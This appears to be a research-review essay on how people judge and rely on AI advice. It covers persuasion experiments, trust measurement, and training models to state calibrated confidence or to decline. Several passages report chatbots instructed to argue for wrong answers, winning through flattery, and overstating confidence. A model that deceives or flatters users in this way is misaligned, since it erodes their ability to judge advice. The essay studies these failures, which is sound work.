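The fourth experiment had 263 decision-makers, all of whom received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, their final answer matched the adviser's 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was a chatbot and 65 per cent when it was a human. A helpful record made the chatbot much more persuasive than a mixed record did, but made little difference to how persuasive the human advisers were.

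That does not mean people would generally prefer a chatbot to a knowledgeable person. The human advisers were other participants, who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them and often didn't understand it. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile high. Advisers who were right may not have got credit for it because they explained the answer poorly.

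### How much the truth helps

Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and found that the chatbots won 81 per cent of disagreements when they argued for the right answer and 71 per cent when they argued for the wrong one. False answers were only somewhat harder to defend, so an adviser's record still matters. In the terms of Schemmer and colleagues, the RAIR was 81 per cent and the RSR 29 per cent, meaning that participants corrected most of their errors but also gave up most of their right answers.

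The truth had a larger advantage when people were more confident in their first answer. The researchers estimated the advantage at about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50 per cent confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90 per cent confident. It also seemed to require a conversation. In the third experiment, among participants who received no feedback, one-line hints were no more convincing when true than when false. A person who knows something about the subject may be able to expose a weak argument by questioning it.

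This is limited protection, because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, as 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

Even participants who resisted a false claim did not become more sceptical of the adviser. In the second experiment, the unhelpful chatbot won 53 per cent of disagreements over the first four conversations and the helpful one won 83 per cent, but the two did equally well in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

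Participants also struggled to work out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, feedback exposed every error, yet people who used the unhelpful chatbot thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A user who takes the effect of a hidden sales instruction for an honest mistake might check the facts more carefully but would have no reason to question the adviser's aims.

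### What successful advisers did

To find out how advisers persuaded people, Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical arguments, false statements and flattery. Flattery was the strategy that best predicted success. When a chatbot flattered the participant, its odds of winning a disagreement were 55 per cent higher, after controlling for whether it was defending the truth and how confident the participant had been. Misleading statements were also associated with success, and appeals to authority with failure.

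Flattery may not have caused the success, since a chatbot might compliment people who are already starting to agree. The researchers also looked at the adviser's opening message alone and controlled for what the participant had just written. Flattery was then the only feature that predicted success, and the odds of success were about two and a half times as high when the adviser used it. An experiment that assigned flattery at random would be a better test. Flattery is not essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive while using it in only 8 per cent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5.

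People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. Only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

All these results come from short puzzles in which participants had no money at stake and probably little emotional interest. The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth recruited adults online but gave all of them feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without it comes only from students. Five conversations in one sitting are also much less experience than months of use. A chatbot following instructions to lie may argue for a wrong answer more or less persuasively than one that is simply mistaken.

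### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't judge a piece of advice can still decline to answer. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The three results come from different groups of participants. The fall from 44 to 3 per cent, in the second experiment, was the largest of the five. In the others, when nobody was paid for accuracy, 17 to 36 per cent of responses were "I don't know" or the equivalent without AI, and at most 6 per cent with it. The accuracy figures pool several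 experiments, and only one experiment measured confidence.

Every participant answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. From the second experiment onwards, anyone who received advice saw one of three recorded answers from that model. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, failed the hardest question but were often right on the rest.

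The drop in accuracy does not show how accurate people are with AI advice in general, because the researchers selected questions on which the advice would be wrong. It does show that the advice replaced things people knew as well as filling gaps. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right.

The fall in "I don't know" responses is more likely to generalise. Marcoccia and colleagues expect it wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer, but they accept that nobody has tested whether it would be as large if the advice were usually right. The poor quality of the advice doesn't rule out that participants were sensibly delegating to the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong,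 and someone who has found chatbots useful before might reasonably expect an answer to be better than none.

Relying on AI is harder to defend as sensible delegation in the experiments with payments. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining, so answering paid only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. The fourth experiment reminded people of this rule at every question, yet those with AI declined only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without it. People with AI were right 16 per cent of the time and, if that share covers all six questions, wrong 76 per cent of the time, so they lost about 6 cents a question. People without AI were right 27 per cent of the time and wrong 32 per cent, so they lost about half a cent a question.

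The payments made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and those with access to it became more accurate. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it often does above search results, and the pattern was similar. It is unknown whether larger stakes would make people more cautious.

Research described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* also found inflated confidence among people who solved logic puzzles with AI. They were highly confident in their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong, and most accepted the AI's output without seriously challenging or checking it.

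### Inferring an adviser's confidence

People who can't judge an answer may go by how confident the adviser seems. According to earlier research reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people ask for advice more readily when they believe the adviser is expert or confident, and less readily when they are confident themselves. When an adviser does not state its confidence, people have to infer it.

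*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge the confidence of others. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the choice was fast and when it was correct. They also gave higher ratings when the pattern was easier to see, but only if the choice was correct. People's real confidence varies in a similar way, so these are sensible cues for judging how confident other people are.

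But participants judged the robot to be more confident than the person (54 against 46), although the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way. The gap also appeared when the researchers called the machine a computer algorithm and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population, but not when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In another experiment, participants could revise their choices after receiving advice, and they accepted the algorithm's advice more often than another person's.

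The last experiment traced this illusion to beliefs about ability. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. The researchers then made both algorithms 65 per cent accurate and stopped giving feedback. Participants still thought the formerly better one was more confident. Someone who believes an adviser is competent may therefore read confidence into its behaviour and treat that confidence as a further reason to trust it, although the impression comes from her own belief.

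Colombatto and Fleming did not use chatbots, and most of their tasks involved looking at images. But if people also treat a chatbot's speed as a sign of certainty, it could mislead them. A person who answers a question about medicines instantly has probably come across it before, whereas a chatbot's speed also depends on the length of its answer, the load on the company's computers and settings that limit how long it works on a question. After OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, some users may have thought the faster answers were more certain.

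### When people do tell the difference

Research on human advisers is more encouraging. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 experiment in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events. Advisers gave a best guess and a range, and participants learned which advisers were better even without feedback. A very wide range suggests that an adviser doesn't know the answer, and someone who can't remember the date of the American constitution can still tell that 1450 is wrong.

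*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes a more general way to learn how good advisers are without feedback. When you are sure of an answer, anyone who disagrees is probably wrong, so you can judge advisers by how often they agree with you in those cases.

A general version of the earlier calculation about agreement shows when this works. If the user answers a two-option question correctly with probability c, the adviser does so with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

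probability of agreement = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

The difference in agreement between a good adviser and a bad one is therefore

(2c − 1) × (a of the good adviser − a of the bad adviser)

If the good adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the bad one 50 per cent, a user who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with the good one 32 percentage points more often. A user who is only guessing will agree with both equally often and learn nothing about which is better. The difference depends on how often the user is right, not on how sure she feels. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were right on only 55 per cent of their most confident answers. At that accuracy, the difference would be only 4 points.

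Jones and colleagues also removed this cue by design. Every chatbot agreed with its user in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its record, so users could not tell from agreement which one was better. Their experiments therefore show that people struggle to learn from the content of a conversation alone, and may underestimate what users learn when they ask about things they partly know. But in ordinary use, a sycophantic or matched adviser removes this cue too.

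Experts have much more knowledge to test advice against. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient's chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, both before and after seeing a recommendation presented as an AI's. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extremely high or low doses. In pilot tests described in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, other doctors agreed with 93 per cent of the researchers' labelling of recommendations as safe or unsafe.

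The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. They either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion in 92 per cent of the unsafe cases. The nurse, following a script, tried to change their minds and succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

This is clear evidence that the doctors could tell safe advice from unsafe, but the unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the result. They also tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors, who looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not return to the chart or the monitor to investigate. These doctors seem to have recognised implausible doses from memory, which would be harder if a dose were only slightly wrong for the patient.

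Rejecting advice doesn't always remove its influence. Doctors did not give significantly different weight to safe and unsafe recommendations. Suppose a doctor first chooses 10 units of a drug and gives advice a weight of 0.2, meaning she moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's recommendation. If the AI recommends 12 units, she raises her dose to 10.4, but if it recommends 40, she raises it to 16. She could refuse to let the AI give 40 units and still prescribe too much herself.

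### How soon the outcome reveals a mistake

People without such expertise depend more on outcomes to judge advice. The experiments gave feedback within seconds, but Jones and colleagues point out that in everyday life feedback may be delayed, mixed up with the effects of other causes, or absent. The table sorts some common requests for advice accordingly.

| Advice | When the outcome appears | How clearly it shows whether the advice was right |
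|---|---|---|
| How to fix a spreadsheet formula | Within minutes | Clearly, if the user knows what the result should be |
| How to word a job application | After weeks | Poorly, because it also depends on the other applicants |
| Whether to stop blood-pressure tablets | Perhaps after years | Poorly, because he may feel fine for a long time either way |
| Whether to pay off a mortgage or buy an index fund | After years | Poorly, because luck can reward a bad choice |
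| When to claim a pension | After decades | Fully only once both spouses have died |
| Who was in the wrong in a quarrel | Perhaps never | Hardly at all |

Even quick feedback can be incomplete. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved faulty programs after a few simple tests. Some outcomes are also misleading. If the man stops his tablets and feels no different, he may conclude that the chatbot was right, although high blood pressure often causes no symptoms until it has done damage. If the woman follows her chatbot's advice to confront her sister and the sister stops calling, she may take the silence as further proof that her sister is selfish.

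A hypothetical example shows how slowly people can learn whether an adviser is good when outcomes are unclear. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good, giving right advice 80 per cent of the time, or poor, giving right advice 60 per cent of the time. A user follows ten pieces of advice, and eight turn out to be right. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.8 / 0.6, and each wrong one by 0.2 / 0.4. The odds become about 2.5 to 1, so she can be 71 per cent sure that the adviser is good. Now suppose she can't tell directly whether advice was right, and that right advice appears to work 60 per cent of the time and wrong advice 40 per cent. A good adviser's advice will then appear to work 56 per cent of the time, and a poor one's 52 per cent. If six of the ten pieces of advice appear to work, she can be only 52 per cent sure that the adviser is good.

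Most people make fewer than ten mortgage decisions in their lives, and by the time they know how the first one turned out, the developer will have replaced the model that advised them. A bank or pension provider could learn faster whether the advice was good by comparing the outcomes of thousands of customers, but it would have to allow for differences between those who followed the advice and those who didn't.

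A user can get some feedback by asking a chatbot questions she already knows the answers to. By the formula for agreement, these questions are informative only if she really does know the answers, and they should come from the same field as the advice she needs. A retired nurse could ask about drugs she gave for years before asking about a new one. Suzy, who had to decide when to claim her pension, probably knows the answers to few questions about pensions. A chatbot could answer all of those correctly and still fail to ask about her spouse's health.

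## Whether stated trust predicts what people do

A retired nurse may trust a chatbot more after testing it on drugs she knows, but her health depends on what she does with its next answer. Many of the experiments on agreement, warmth and shared opinions recorded how people rated an adviser, but few recorded decisions in which people had something to lose.

Trust ratings do contain information. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes two trust scales whose scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was. The shorter scale, with three items, also predicted people's stated intention to rely on the system, but this doesn't show whether they went on to rely on it.

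People also rely on AI that they say they doubt. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told interviewers that they doubted AI's competence, especially in mathematics, yet used it when they were stuck at two in the morning with nobody else to ask. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the unhelpful chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61 per cent had adopted its answer in the last conversation.

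### A donation discussed with a chatbot or a person

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with a decision about real money. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The researchers promised to split the money as the winner had decided. Of the 572 people in the final sample, 423 made this decision: 144 after a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, 150 after a chat with another participant, and 129 without advice. The rest were the human advisers.

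| | Chatbot | Person | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Trustworthiness rating | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rationality rating | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Rating of how convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Sycophancy rating | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

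All four ratings were significantly higher for the chatbot, but donations did not differ significantly. Some of the chatbot's higher ratings may have been warranted, because it wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation.

When chatbot and human advisers named a sum, they suggested nearly the same one, so the equal donations can't show whether people relied more on the adviser they trusted more. Someone who followed the chatbot because she trusted it would have given about as much as someone who followed a stranger. A chatbot that argued for an unusual amount would have provided a better test. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much less, which Maier and colleagues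 attribute to the model accommodating the user's perspective.

People with the chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than people without an adviser, but the reported test implies that the difference could plausibly range from about £10 less to £1 more. Averages can also hide changes of mind, because people who raise their donations offset people who lower them.

Participants' beliefs about who they were talking to also complicate the ratings. Everyone who talked to the chatbot knew it was a chatbot, but only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, even though the researchers had told them so. Among the advisers, 60 per cent believed the person they were advising was human. The main results held among pairs in which both people believed the other was human, except that chatbot users no longer reported changing their minds more than people with human advisers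 did.

Trust also correlated only weakly (0.17) with chatbot users' own accounts of whether they had changed their minds. The correlation was 0.42 among people with human advisers, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment could not have shown whether anyone's trust was appropriate, because there is no correct donation.

### Dermatologists and an imperfect AI

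Diagnoses can be right or wrong, so a medical experiment can test whether trust helps people separate good advice from bad. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years' experience on average, to judge 24 images of skin lesions each. The doctors placed a slider between benign and malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers simulated the AI, made it wrong on five images and told the doctors that it was about 80 per cent accurate. Afterwards, the doctors rated their trust in it on a five-point scale.

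Most people kept their own answers. They corrected only 10 per cent of their errors when the advice was right (RAIR) and kept 86 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong (RSR). Their accuracy rose from about 64 to 65 per cent, although they would have scored 79 per cent by always copying the AI.

Doctors who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1 per cent of the variance in RAIR and 21 per cent in RSR, but its own test results imply much smaller figures. In a regression with one predictor,

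share of variance explained = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

where F is the test statistic. With the reported F values of 13.9 and 10.2, and 222 degrees of freedom, the shares are about 6 and 4 per cent. The published percentages are close to the square roots of these shares, so they are probably correlations that the paper mislabelled. For the weight of advice, where F was almost the same as for RAIR, the paper itself gives 5.8 per cent.

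In the regressions, each extra point of trust was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 points lower. Out of every 100 judgments, about 26 were errors that right advice could correct, and 11 were right answers that wrong advice could spoil. An extra point of trust was therefore associated with about 1.3 more corrections and 0.7 more right answers lost. This small net gain depended on the AI being right most of the time. More trusting doctors accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, and there was no sign that they were better at telling the two apart.

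Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in this AI. Through that trust, they were more likely to switch to the AI's advice when it was right and they had been wrong (a higher RAIR), but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong (a lower RSR). This also counts against the suggestion in Lee and See's review that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a machine can do.

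Some features of the study make the relationship uncertain. The regressions compared doctors, and each doctor had on average only two or three cases that counted towards RSR. A doctor with two such cases can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and this noise could hide a stronger relationship. The scoring also counted any slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a doctor who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion went from right to wrong by becoming slightly less sure. And because the trust questionnaire came last, following the AI may have raised doctors' trust, rather than trust leading them to follow the AI.

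*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in a task for laypeople. In the study, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Trust correlated at 0.25 both with agreeing with the AI and with switching to its answer after a disagreement, so it explained about 6 per cent of the variation in each. Participants who felt they knew more about universities trusted the AI more but did not rely on it more. They were paid a flat fee and the decisions were imaginary, so mistakes had no consequences for them.

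### Trust recorded before each decision

Researchers can test whether trust predicts reliance by asking people how much they trust an AI before they decide whether to follow its advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) did this over 30 consecutive problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again and learned who had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the participant's behaviour on the next problem. Each correct final answer earned 10 cents, so following wrong advice cost participants a little money.

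Here trust did predict whether the doctors relied on the AI too much or too little. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

Across the three versions of the experiment, trust correlated with switching to the AI's answer at 0.80 to 0.95. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.25 in the study by Spillner and colleagues, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all participants' decisions, grouped them by trust rating and correlated the ratings with each group's average rate of switching. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so a correlation of 0.9 between averages is compatible with much weaker predictions about any one person. With pooled decisions, the high-trust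 ones may also come mostly from certain people, who might have followed the AI for other reasons. The first experiment included only 20 doctors.

Further experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason suggest a practical use for trust ratings. When a participant's rating rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong, and overreliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing such reasons every time helped less. The researchers could not reliably identify moments of very high or very low trust from participants' behaviour alone. Ratings can therefore provide information that a record of decisions doesn't, although they don't measure whether those decisions were good.

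### When following the AI costs money

Larger payments or losses might make people's actions differ more from their ratings. In *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck studied advice in a game played for money. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, describes the design. A player either keeps a sum or sends all of it to a partner. If sent, the sum triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. Sending the money pays on average only if partners return half more than two-thirds of the time. In one round, the player receives advice based on the partner's past decisions. The advice is labelled as coming from an expert or from an AI.

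The published experiment found that just knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to overrely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment, which often left them worse off and sometimes left others worse off too. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about the source of advice can make them rely on it to their detriment. It is weaker evidence about whether trust scores predict reliance, because the experiment varied the label and not people's trust. The label may have raised trust or made people feel less responsible for the choice.

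*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) comes closer to identifying what people believed. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they had a poor AI adviser and weren't told its quality, they detected the truth less often than they could have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality. Believing the adviser was highly competent therefore did harm only when the belief was wrong, which a questionnaire about competence could not have shown without a test of the adviser.

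Reliance can also change for reasons that have little to do with the adviser. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which changing how participants were rewarded reduced overreliance and improved joint performance. Studies that pay a flat fee may therefore overstate how often people would follow wrong advice when thinking for themselves is worth the effort.

Some economists avoid the gap between ratings and actions by defining trust through behaviour. *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch's survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026, suggests understanding trust as calibrated reliance. This makes trust easier to observe, but leaves no term for the attitude of the students who used AI at night while doubting it. Those students might be more likely than students who believed in it to stop using it once a tutor became available.

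### What a study has to measure

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review recorded both ratings and behaviour, which are most useful together. The experiments differ in what else they recorded.

| Experiment | Was some advice known to be wrong? | First decision recorded? | When participants rated trust | Reward for a good decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | No right answer | Yes, with an adviser | After the decision | None, but real money at stake |
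| Küper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | After all decisions | None |
| Spillner and colleagues | Yes | For about half of participants | After all decisions | None |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Yes | Yes | Before each decision but the first | 10 cents |

To show whether people trust advice appropriately, a study needs to measure how accurate the advice is and what each person decides before and after receiving it. In the UK trial, a large share of participants reported following the advice, but that alone could not show that their trust was deserved.

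Studies should also vary the accuracy of the advice in ways that participants could detect. If everyone uses one adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, researchers can't say whether a trust score of 4 out of 5 is too high or too low, because the scale has no fixed relation to accuracy. If they use two advisers of different accuracy, or one that is better at tax than at medicine, they can check whether trust and reliance are higher where the advice is better.

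However, recording people's first decision can affect their final one. Spillner and colleagues asked about half of their participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer, a step that some designers recommend to make people think. These participants had about 58 per cent higher odds of accepting wrong advice than those who saw the answer at once. A study can check for this effect by letting some people see the advice immediately, as most chatbot users do, and comparing their final decisions with everyone else's.

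A study also needs to measure the outcome. For a science question, the accuracy of the final answer is enough, but when the outcome takes years to appear, independent experts can score the advice in the meantime. A pension provider testing a chatbot could ask customers how much they trust it, record what they planned to do before using it and what they did afterwards, and compare their trust and their behaviour with the experts' scores.

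## Whether an adviser can be trained to show its doubts

Suppose the pension provider found that customers trusted its chatbot more than the experts' scores justified. A general warning might reduce their trust in its good answers as well as its bad ones. If the chatbot instead showed which of its answers were doubtful, customers could apply Lee and See's standard, that trust should match capability, to each answer.

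An invented example shows the possible benefit. A user answers 75 per cent of questions correctly on her own, whatever the subject. Her adviser is right 95 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 55 per cent of the time on the other half. She scores 75 per cent whether she always follows it or never does, so raising or lowering her overall trust makes no difference. If she follows it only on the questions where it is strong, she scores 85 per cent.

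To do this she needs an adviser whose stated confidence is accurate, and she has to act on what it states.

### A reward for honest confidence

An adviser is well calibrated if about 60 of every 100 answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Ordinary training on questions with an answer key doesn't encourage this. The developer gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on knowledge, and overstating confidence brings no penalty.

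Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The researchers call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

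Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model's stated confidence is 60 per cent, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If its stated confidence is 95 per cent, the penalty is 0.0025 when the answer is right and about 0.90 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty rises to about 0.36.

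| Stated confidence | Expected penalty | Expected reward under RLCR | Expected reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For an answer with any probability p of being right,

expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the probability the model states. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the model's reward is highest when it states the true probability.

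The reward for correctness prevents a model trained this way from deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would incur no Brier penalty. When confidence is honest, the expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, the chance of being right. Using the logarithmic score, another standard measure for forecasts, as the penalty can fail to prevent this. An honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence would earn 0.

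### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed, as Suzy's chatbot did. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

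To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.37 means stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
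|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other questions, it did much better than ordinary training, which had made calibration worse than in the base model, but its 21-point gap was still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

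The results on unfamiliar questions matter more for personal advice. Such advice has no answer key, so a chatbot would have to carry over its calibration from questions that do have one. But all six of the other question sets also had answer keys, so the experiment can't show how well calibration would carry over to personal advice.

Good calibration isn't enough, either. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time and states 62 per cent confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its user can't tell which answers to doubt. Training with RLCR made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though still far from reliable. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

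Most of the benefit came from the reward. Just prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09. Adding the analysis to RLCR lowered the error further but more than doubled the length of the output.

### Training a model to decline

A simpler approach is to let the model say "I don't know". Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering pays on average only if

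p − λ(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed λ / (1 + λ). With λ at 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With λ at 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

The researchers trained the model Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems with several values of λ. The table shows three of the results. The last column gives each model's score if a wrong answer loses ten times as many points as a right answer earns.

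| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | −25 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 25 |
| λ = 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 35 |

Under the mild penalty, the model gave up one right answer for every five errors it avoided. Under the severe penalty (λ = 10), it gave up about 25 more right answers than the λ = 1 model to avoid 3.5 more wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be true for a dangerous drug interaction but is unlikely for the choice of a restaurant.

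Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty λ of 1 for homework and 100 for medical diagnosis, but their results raise doubts about the second figure. When they trained a smaller model on logic puzzles, a λ of 20 led it to decline every question. At lower penalties, it learned to decline mostly the hard puzzles.

Instructions are a poor substitute for this training. The researchers told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The models typically declined less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. Models released since then may respond better.

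### Doubts that models have but don't mention

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether newer commercial models recognise and express their doubts. In the puzzle it used, a person sees a target pattern and describes its pieces one at a time. The AI can't see the pattern and has to pick each piece from 24 similar ones. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the AI should ask which one they mean.

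GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53 per cent of the time. Its internal probabilities for its choices implied an average confidence of 97 per cent. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice was 55 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.15. The model could report its uncertainty fairly accurately on request, but seldom did so unprompted. It asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of turns, compared with 16.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 6.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

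The models also showed almost no extra doubt when making one kind of error. Vague instructions made them less accurate and less certain. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but hardly changed their certainty, because they often chose a lookalike with almost as much confidence as they chose the right piece. An adviser that confused two medicines with similar names might show just as little doubt.

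### Hedges in the right and wrong places

The same researchers then tested whether people could make use of hedges. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice, undo it or ask for more information. Each person saw one of five versions. The AI was right on about 36 per cent of the turns.

| What people saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
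|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges the researchers placed on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones. A precise description helped a lot, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. A chatbot could similarly tell Suzy that it has assumed her spouse is in good health.

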